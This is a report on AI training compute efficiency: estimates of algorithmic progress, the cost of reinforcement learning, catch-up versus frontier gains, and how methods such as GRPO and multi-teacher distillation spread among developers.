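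These disclosures suggest that cheaper training methods have not kept the total cost of reinforcement learning low for developers competing on general performance. The disclosures come from only a few companies, and savings are only one possible cause of the growth. Agent tasks need longer attempts with any method, and Reflection had raised about $4.7 billion, which allowed it to spend more. But Reflection also reports that Beam's scores were still rising when training ended. While more training keeps improving scores, a developer that halves the cost of each attempt has a reason to run twice as many.

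More training can also reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. Reflection trained Beam to avoid needlessly long answers, even correct ones. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, describes this as the company's main argument to business customers. Reflection claims that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the compute of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reach similar scores on advanced reasoning tests. The company calculated this from active parameters and average answer length, leaving out attention and prompt processing, so actual savings may differ.

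Reflection has not published a price for its reinforcement learning run. At the $5 an hour assumed for Trinity's B300s, it would be about $35 million. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection pays SpaceXAI $150 million a month, about four times that estimate, for GB300s and other hardware under a deal that runs from July 2026 through 2029. That comes to $6.3 billion over 42 months, and a separate contract with the cloud company Nebius adds $1 billion. Reflection may never spend the full amount, because either side can end the SpaceXAI lease on 90 days' notice, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Reflection also has around 230 employees to pay.

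A developer can still do a small training run by starting from somebody else's model. RadixArk built DaisyRose on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, using 128 chips to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. The run took 63,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $126,000 at $2 each. It raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long command-line tasks, from 5.6 to 12.0 percent. RadixArk reports that its training software processed twice as many tokens per second as an open-source alternative, which would have needed about 126,000 GPU-hours for the same run.

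The 63,000 hours again cover only the final run. RadixArk and a partner company built thousands of candidate tasks to get the 1,200 they used, tested the original model on every one, and repaired or removed those it could pass without solving them. The project's sandboxes ran for nine weeks, three and a half times as long as the final run.

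## Estimates of efficiency gains across the field

Each saving described so far comes from one method in one comparison. Researchers have also tried to estimate how much all improvements together reduce the compute needed to train a language model. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed result, such as a given benchmark score. It includes gains from both better training data and better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it "software progress".

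Researchers state the rate either as a yearly factor or as a halving time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), it halves every 12 × 0.693 / 1.099 = 7.6 months. A result that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 10²⁴ after two years.

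Estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times per year. Over two years, those rates would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 9 at the low end and 3,600 at the high end.

### Fitting lines and equations to released models

Researchers estimate the rate of efficiency gains from released models, using each model's release date, score and estimated training compute. One approach is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to compute over time. The slope gives the factor by which the compute needed to reach that score falls each year. Another approach is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date, using all the models at once.

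*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites this estimate, as roughly 2 to 6 times per year. But the paper's data end before the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with newer data widens the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times per year.

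The equation also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, but they can differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need for the same capability, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). If the developers with the best methods also buy the most compute, the equation can't separate the effect of better methods on scores from the effect of more compute. Epoch AI's article, by an author of the 2024 study, calls this objection potentially devastating.

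### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Benchmarks make long comparisons difficult because models soon score close to 100 percent on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

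Ho and colleagues then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods by using three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, doubling the compute raised capability by 0.116. The most capable models gained another 0.297 per year that compute did not explain. This is as much as about 2.6 doublings of compute would have added (0.297/0.116), so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2^2.6, or about 6, each year.

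The range for the yearly efficiency factor is 1 to 50, mainly because the effect of compute is uncertain. Each Llama generation had only four models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they tracked the most compute-efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. They left out distilled models, whose own training compute doesn't reflect everything that went into them.

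### How quickly others catch up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. It fits a separate trend line for each score level. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

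| Estimate | Models from | Yearly factor | Range | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | up to 2025 | 9 | 3–40 | 3.8 |
| MIRI, median of score levels | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 by level | 3.0 |
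| MIRI, weighted average of score levels | 2023–2025 | 57 | 9–30,000 by level | 2.1 |

The factor of 30,000 comes from a line through six models released within seven months. Without that score level, the weighted average would fall from 57 to 25, so the median is the better summary. Very short intervals can produce even larger factors. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

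A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result depended on two models known for using a lot of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The reader withdrew the claim after removing them lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16. Other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks, and some test questions end up in the training data, both of which make progress look faster than it is. MIRI's overall guess is a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The critic also thought 3 was too low for catch-up.

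### Why catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier

Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that reaches a score no earlier model has reached. A year later, another developer gets the same score with 5 × 10²³ FLOP by training a smaller model on the first model's answers, so catch-up progress is a factor of 20. By then, the laboratory has also trained a better model, again with 10²⁵ FLOP. If its old methods would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model, progress at the frontier over the same year is a factor of 3.

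Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up progress, where both models being compared exist. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate how an old method would have performed with more compute than anyone gave it.

Distillation widens the gap between the two measures because only developers behind the frontier have a stronger teacher to learn from. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Catch-up also looks faster when the first model to reach a score was inefficient. Later developers also start out knowing that the score is possible.

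The catch-up rate is therefore the better guide to how soon developers with less compute can reach a given capability. It is less useful for estimating how far the leading laboratories could advance with a fixed amount of compute.

### Accounting for a factor of 22,000

An efficiency gain of 2.7 times per year compounds to about 20,000 times in a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible.

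Researchers first ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one component at a time. They trained small models with older and newer versions of components such as the optimiser, which uses the model's errors to update its parameters, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 compared with the old design, because the improvements overlapped, as they did with faster generation.

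Gundlach and colleagues could not test every innovation, so they took some figures from other studies: about 2× for mixture of experts, up to 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The combined gain is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain could come from methods that save more as training runs grow. The most important one in the study is the Transformer, the attention-based network behind current language models. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before.

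Developers can also gain efficiency by dividing compute better between parameters and training text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws, most additional compute should go into larger models. A developer with 100 times as much compute would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 10 in this case. The two recommendations are close for small runs and differ more as compute grows.

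Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains are:

| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352× |
| From the 2020 division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

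### Two scaling curves that cross

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how a method can save nothing in a small run and a great deal in a large one. If C is training compute in FLOP, the part of the loss that training can still reduce is:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- early Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The Transformer's curve starts higher but falls faster. These formulas give the following results:

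| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹² | 5.8 | 5.8 | about the same |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 2.8 | 14× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.1 | 1.5 | 130× |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1,300× |

The last figure combines the early Transformer with Chinchilla's division of compute and corresponds to 352 × 3.7 in the previous table. A researcher who tested both designs near 3 × 10¹² FLOP would see no reason to switch. The saving from the same Transformer grew almost a hundredfold between the second row and the last.

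Only the row for 10¹⁶ FLOP is close to the experiments. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The crossing point lies below the range used for the fits, and the 2023 estimate lies about five orders of magnitude above the largest LSTM runs. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, would put the total saving between 485 and 35,860. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is therefore much better than the evidence for its size in 2023.

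The growth also makes the yearly rate depend on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, efficiency rises by about 63 percent per year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense Transformers if the saving over them is a constant factor of 2. That saving may not be constant, since Tian and colleagues found that it grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues from this that the share of progress that depends on scale may be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

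If much of the progress depends on scale, a developer with little compute benefits less from it. Forethought illustrates this with an earlier version of the study, which estimated a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and the halving time 13 months instead of about 7. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop improving a model once compute stops growing.

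This seems to conflict with MIRI's finding that small models catch up very quickly. But Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict the next token after training on the same text. Their comparison didn't include distillation, better data or reinforcement learning, which could explain much of the rapid catch-up because they raise benchmark scores without a larger pre-training run.

### How much comes from better data

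Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of developers' measured efficiency gains have come from better training text. Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

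At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the 2025 recipe by 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over six years, compared with 44 if the two factors had multiplied. This is a factor of 1.57 per year, so the compute needed halved every 18 months, more than twice the halving time in the 2024 study. Patel and Han say their rate may be too low for the field as a whole because their runs were too small to show gains that grow with scale and because they did not test better tokenizers, synthetic data or newly collected text.

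Data may not account for such a large share of the gains at the frontier either. Removing poor text helps a small model because it has little capacity, but a large model can use much more text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the text worked better. The Transformer shows the opposite pattern, with gains that grow with compute, so a small test can overstate some savings and miss others.

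### What the estimates miss about reasoning models

Most estimates count only pre-training compute, because developers rarely publish how much they use in later stages. The omission mattered little when those stages were small, but Beam's reinforcement learning may have taken more GPU-hours than its pre-training.

Suppose one model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, and a later model matches it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning. The saving is fivefold if only pre-training is counted, but 2.5-fold if reinforcement learning is included. If a third model also used 10²⁴ FLOP to write worked solutions for training the later model, the saving falls to twofold, even before counting the compute used to train the third model.

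Longer answers also complicate estimates of efficiency gains, because they raise scores but use more compute each time the model runs. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, R1-Zero's AIME score rose by almost nine points. A study that compares only scores and training compute would count this as algorithmic progress, even though each question took 16 times as much computation to answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but with much higher running costs.

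Measuring the price of running a model at a fixed score avoids part of this problem, because the price includes the cost of longer answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of a given score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 3.22 per year for open-weight models, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. This factor doesn't measure training efficiency, because it leaves out what developers spent on training, and a firm can lower the price by training a small model for longer or distilling a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise notes that several estimates of 3 to 4 times per year measure different things, so they don't independently confirm one another.

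Epoch AI's article gives a guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year when all training compute is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Its author stresses how uncertain this is, and no direct measurement supports it.

Forethought wrote in August 2026 that no study had measured how the compute savings from reinforcement learning change with the amount of training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues had done for pre-training. Forethought expects larger runs to benefit more, partly because small models stop improving at lower scores. A clean experiment would be difficult because a model's results also depend on all its earlier training.

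## How quickly developers have adopted each other's methods

When a developer finds a cheaper way to train a model, its costs fall at once. Other developers benefit only after they have heard of the method, obtained what they need to use it and made it work. Knowledge of a method, the means to use it (chips, data, software and skilled staff) and the capability it gave its inventor don't always spread together.

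NVIDIA has adopted several of these methods, but its model still trails a similar one from Alibaba on some tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained the model with DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO's filter for uniform groups, and multi-teacher distillation. The model uses 3 billion parameters per token, as does Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. NVIDIA's model scores higher on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 87.2 against 74.6. But it solves only 50.2 percent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 69.2 percent for Alibaba's model, and scores 76.1 against 84.2 on the science questions in GPQA.

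The methods helped. An earlier NVIDIA model built on the same base solved only 38.8 percent of the bugs. NVIDIA designs chips, so a shortage of them is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer model needs pre-training richer in knowledge and more reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

Developers can also reproduce a capability without being told the method behind it. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later. According to Raschka, the paper on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on the same day as DeepSeek's, so the two companies can hardly have copied each other's papers. More likely, o1 had shown both companies that long reasoning was worth training for, and each worked out its own way to do it.

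### Dates of publication and adoption

Khatri and colleagues record which developers used which reinforcement learning methods up to October 2025. They trace asynchronous training to a 2024 paper by Noukhovitch and colleagues, and report that the French company Mistral used PipelineRL for its reasoning model Magistral. Three Chinese reports extend the record into 2026: Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

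The third column gives early documented use by another developer, though actual use may have begun sooner. All the developers are companies except the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and Noukhovitch's group of researchers.

| Method | First published | Early use elsewhere | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-checked rewards, as a named stage | Nov 2024: Tülu 3 (Allen Institute, US) | Dec 2024: DeepSeek-V3 (China) | Kimi k1.5 and Qwen3 (China), Magistral (France), Nemotron-Cascade 2 (US) |
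| GRPO | 2024: DeepSeekMath (China) | 2025: MiniMax-M1 (China), Magistral (France) | GLM-5 (China), Nemotron-Cascade 2 (US) |
| DAPO's changes to GRPO | 2025: ByteDance (China) | Oct 2025: Meta (US) | GLM-5 (China), Nemotron-Cascade 2 (US) |
| CISPO | 2025: MiniMax-M1 (China) | Oct 2025: Meta (US) | – |
| Fine-grained experts | 2024: DeepSeekMoE (China) | 2025: Qwen3 (China) | MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 (China) |
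| Asynchronous training | 2024: Noukhovitch and colleagues | 2025: Magistral (France), Qwen3 (China) | Meta (US), GLM-5 (China) |
| Multi-teacher distillation | Jan 2026: MiMo-V2-Flash (China) | Mar 2026: Nemotron-Cascade 2 (US) | DeepSeek-V4 (China), Nemotron 3 Ultra (US), Solar Open 2 (South Korea) |

The one-month gap in the first row probably doesn't reflect copying. Lambert says on Interconnects that DeepSeek was already training V3 on verifiable rewards without using the name. A month is also very little time to read a paper, train a large model with its method and release the result.

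Other rows show clearer borrowing. *GLM-5* reports the same clipping limits as DAPO. Khatri and colleagues describe ScaleRL, developed largely at Meta, as a combination of existing methods, including two from MiniMax and a way of scaling advantages that Mistral had used. Methods from China and France can thus end up in an American recipe within about a year.

Developers often adopt only part of a method. DeepSeek's fine-grained design combines many small experts with shared ones. Xiaomi kept the small experts, with 256 per layer and eight active per token, but dropped the shared ones. Zhipu also uses 256 experts, but reduced the number of layers to 80 so that chips would exchange less data.

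Some methods are also easier to adopt than others. A developer settles the number and size of its experts before pre-training, so it usually has to wait for its next base model to change them. A new formula for updating the model can go into the next reinforcement learning run. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, multi-teacher distillation changes only the line of GRPO that calculates the advantage. This may explain why it has the shortest lag in the table among methods that developers seem to have borrowed.

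### Ten months from R1 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3, a fully open reasoning model with public data as well as parameters, in November 2025, ten months after R1. Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, discussed the delay on Interconnects in 2026.

The institute had moved a method between its own models much faster. It published Tülu 3 in November 2024 and OLMo 2 in December, and Lambert says the team simply applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2. Adapting the recipe for reasoning was harder. DeepSeek had built R1 in rounds, using models trained by reinforcement learning to write fine-tuning data for later ones. For Olmo 3, the team instead kept the sequence of stages from Tülu 3 and added long reasoning to it.

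Lambert thinks this is easier than rebuilding R1's recipe but leaves less room for later improvement. He also doubts that R1's approach would have been worthwhile at Olmo's sizes, roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. Timbers thinks the turnaround was reasonable, though he would have preferred six months.

Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days, less than a fifth of the ten-month delay. The team needed the rest for work such as preparing data, writing software and running experiments.

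Lambert puts much of the blame on the institute's small size. A complicated recipe needs several groups preparing data and training models in parallel, and the institute couldn't divide the work among as many groups as a large company can. If he is right, skilled people and the ability to coordinate them were scarcer than knowledge of the method. However, his account is a participant's recollection, and neither he nor Timbers breaks down how the months were spent.

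The institute drew on other models' answers as well as DeepSeek's paper. Lambert says that most of the fine-tuning data came from strong open-weight models, largely Qwen and DeepSeek. Olmo 3 therefore learned to reason partly from models that could already do so. Without those models' answers, the team would have had to produce long worked solutions some other way, and ten months might not have been enough.

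By then DeepSeek was using a newer method. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it trained six specialist models separately and then combined what they had learned. When Lambert and Timbers spoke in 2026, people at the Allen Institute were discussing how to implement multi-teacher distillation. Timbers described the code change as straightforward, but Lambert said they had not yet scaled their recipe that far. The institute knew about the method but did not yet have the organisation needed to use it.

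### Multi-teacher distillation after MiMo-V2-Flash

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, which Xiaomi published in January 2026, presented multi-teacher distillation as a new way to finish training. It credits the underlying idea, having a teacher grade a student's own attempts, to papers from 2023 and 2024 and to a 2025 article by Thinking Machines Lab. Xiaomi's contribution was to use this idea to combine a set of specialist models into one.

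The report's results gave other developers good reason to try the method. On seven of the twelve benchmarks, the best teacher was a separately trained specialist, and the student scored slightly higher than that specialist on five of those seven. On SWE-bench Verified, the student rose from 67.8 to 73.4 percent, close to the specialist's 74.2. It fell furthest short on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, where it scored 45.4 against the specialist's 51.7.

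NVIDIA followed in March. Yang and colleagues cite Xiaomi's report and use three teachers, all versions of the model saved earlier in their own training. One was the fine-tuned model, which was already good at mathematics. The method was easy to try because NVIDIA already had the teachers and the reinforcement learning software. Training levelled off after 40 to 50 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 20,000 to 26,000 attempts.

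DeepSeek-V4 appeared in April. DeepSeek may have reached the same method as Xiaomi from the same earlier work, although the dates suggest that it copied Xiaomi. In its introduction, *DeepSeek-V4* credits the 2024 work and Thinking Machines Lab, not Xiaomi. DeepSeek had also combined specialist models before V4. Timbers recalls on Interconnects that an updated version of the V3 paper, published after R1, mentioned training specialists in separate areas and combining them. For V3.2, DeepSeek did this by fine-tuning one model on the six specialists' answers and then running GRPO on all areas together. For V4, it combined the specialists using on-policy distillation.

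Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June, with more than ten teachers and two rounds of distillation. Adopting the method at this scale took more than changing a line of code. In a passage that Lambert reads out, NVIDIA says that it couldn't simply combine teachers that had gone through substantially different training. The problem arose because NVIDIA had developed the teachers and the student at the same time.

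Developers have changed the calculation as the method spread, so their models share the same method only in a broad sense. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 leaves out the outcome reward that Xiaomi adds to the teachers' grades. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026), a report on a model for engineering tasks, describes four teachers and uses forward KL divergence instead of Xiaomi's reverse KL. Its calculation compares the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treats all the others as one group. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* also lists KAT-Coder-V2 as a model that combines specialists.

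Some developers used other training methods. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention multi-teacher distillation, but it came out in the same month as Xiaomi's report, so Moonshot had little chance to adopt the method from there.

Microsoft had more time before it released MAI-Thinking-1 in June. It trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their written solutions, and finished with a longer reinforcement learning run. Timbers calls this recipe conservative and thinks it was a good choice for a new team, since he has seen projects collapse when people changed too much at once. He was unsure how much better on-policy distillation is than fine-tuning on specialists' answers. Ma and colleagues found that it had a clear advantage in the comparison described earlier, but on only one model.

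GLM-5 is harder to classify. Lambert and Timbers group it with the models that don't use on-policy distillation, and the summary on Interconnects describes it mainly as a series of reinforcement learning stages. But the paper *GLM-5* describes a final stage very similar to on-policy distillation. Zhipu used the finished models from earlier stages as teachers, gave the student problems from each teacher's training set, and replaced GRPO's advantage with the teacher's grade. The teachers were successive versions of one model instead of specialists trained side by side.

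If Zhipu's method counts as multi-teacher distillation, Zhipu was using the technique in February 2026, a month after Xiaomi's report. That gap is so short that Zhipu may well have been working on the idea before the report came out.

### Papers, weights, software and people

A paper can save the next developer a lot of experimentation. Zhipu adopted sparse attention from DeepSeek, which had used 943.7 billion training tokens to adapt its own model to the mechanism. Zhipu found that 20 billion tokens, about 2% as many, were enough for GLM-5 to match the version of the model that used ordinary attention.

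Zhipu still had to solve some problems itself when it adopted DeepSeek's attention design. During reinforcement learning, the fastest routines for choosing which tokens to attend to gave slightly different results between runs, and training deteriorated badly after a few steps. Zhipu fixed this by using a slower routine that always chose the same tokens for the same input. It also changed the proportions of another part of the design, because DeepSeek had chosen them to suit the H800 chip.

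Papers sometimes give contradictory advice. According to Timbers, the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both recommend changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, over the course of training. One recommends lowering it and the other recommends raising it, so a developer who has read both still has to test which works better.

Developers can pass on a model's abilities more directly by releasing its weights. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write 1.8 million mathematics solutions that use a programming tool, and a variant of it to write 1.9 million without tools. Another 676,000 samples came from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a Qwen3 model judged answers during training. NVIDIA could use these models without knowing how DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba had trained them.

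Weights also come with a description of the network, so others can copy its design. Xiaomi took a detail of MiMo-V2-Flash's attention from gpt-oss. But others can't tell from the weights how a developer trained the model. Raschka can see that gpt-oss offers different levels of reasoning effort, but has to guess how OpenAI trained it to do that.

Developers can also benefit from a competitor's closed model. Zhipu selected problems that its previous model rarely or never solved and kept those that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This gave it hard problems that it knew were solvable, without any information about how OpenAI or Google trains its models.

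Open training software lets developers use a published method without having to program it themselves. AReaL, the asynchronous system from Fu and colleagues, is available as an installable package that includes GRPO and Alibaba's GSPO, with settings for reproducing experiments. The project opened its code repository in February 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. By March 2026, other people had made 320 copies of the repository to work on, according to ecosyste.ms. That number is a better measure of interest than of use, because many people copy a repository and never train anything with it.

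Developers who have the software for a method still need chips to run it. Khatri and colleagues warn that relying on large-scale experiments for progress shuts out most academic researchers. A small team can rent some of the hardware it lacks. Timbers suggests that a new company specialising in later-stage training should start with a service such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, which runs the training on its own hardware, before paying for a large cluster.

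Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Timbers worked at DeepMind before he joined the Allen Institute, and DeepMind had started his office there by hiring a University of Alberta group that studied computer poker. Rishabh Agarwal worked on ScaleRL at Meta and had moved to the start-up Periodic Labs by the time the paper appeared. Hiring leaves the least evidence of the four routes. These examples show that people with relevant knowledge move between developers, but not which methods moved with them or when.

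### What the published record misses

The table dates rule-checked rewards from when the Allen Institute named them, but developers may have used them earlier, since OpenAI must already have had some way of training o1 to reason. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Closed laboratories disclose some figures like these, but readers can't tell from them which methods the companies used.

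Outsiders mostly can't see which methods closed laboratories have adopted. GRPO, CISPO and multi-teacher distillation are all described publicly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have adopted all three without telling anybody. ScaleRL is only a partial exception, because a research paper by people at Meta doesn't establish what Meta uses for its products.

Most of the methods in the table come from China, but this partly reflects who publishes. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories are much more willing to share fine technical details. He also warns that developers choose how to present their recipes, so two recipes that look different when published may be more similar in practice, as with GLM-5.

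The record is also biased towards methods that succeeded. A method that nobody else took up has no adoption date, so a table of adopted methods makes the field look quicker to adopt new ideas than it is. Adoption doesn't prove that a method saves compute. Timbers suspects that many developers dropped training on preference pairs more because of fashion than because of careful testing. He notes that NVIDIA still got large gains on Nemotron 3 Super from reinforcement learning on human preferences, which had also gone out of fashion.

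These gaps can make a lag look shorter or longer than it was. If a closed laboratory was already using multi-teacher distillation in January 2025, NVIDIA adopted the method 14 months after its first use, not two. If another closed laboratory copied it from Xiaomi within weeks, the first adoption came before NVIDIA's.

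## What stays with a few developers

Developers have taken up one another's published methods within months, so it can seem that efficient training will let almost anyone compete with the largest laboratories. The argument runs as follows:

1. Smaller developers are behind mainly because they have less compute.
2. Efficient methods reduce the compute needed for a given result.
3. Published methods are available to everybody.
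4. Smaller developers will therefore catch up with the largest ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A developer with a hundred times as much compute as a rival can use the same methods and will still have a hundred times as much. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that smaller developers will reach results that used to take more compute than they had. There are also reasons to doubt that compute is the main obstacle and that publication gives every developer the same saving.

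### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, so a developer with $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than the same money bought in 2017.

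Their model follows money through two conversions:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the amount spent on compute, f_h converts it into FLOP at current hardware prices, and f_a converts FLOP into performance with current algorithms. Both conversions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the cost of achieving the same performance falls by a factor of 2 × 9 = 18 in two years. A training run that cost $100 million would then cost $5.6 million.

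In a hypothetical example, a developer called Large trains its models with 10²⁶ FLOP, and one called Small uses 10²⁴. We assume that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a performance score, and that Small starts at 40.

| Situation | Small | Large | Large's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Both adopt a method that saves a factor of 10 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Both adopt it, and Large also uses ten times as much compute | 50 | 80 | 30 |
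| Large keeps the method secret | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| The method saves a factor of 5 for Small and 20 for Large | 47 | 73 | 26 |
| Both adopt it, but points above 65 have no practical use | 50 | 65 | 15 |

Suppose a model needs 50 points to find security flaws in software reliably. Training such a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods, so only Large can do it. The new method reduces this to 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts it within Small's reach. By then Large's model scores 70 points and may have abilities that no other developer's model has. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others reach them later.

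Every row in which Large's lead grows has a real counterpart. The largest training budgets have risen from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Some savings also grow with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

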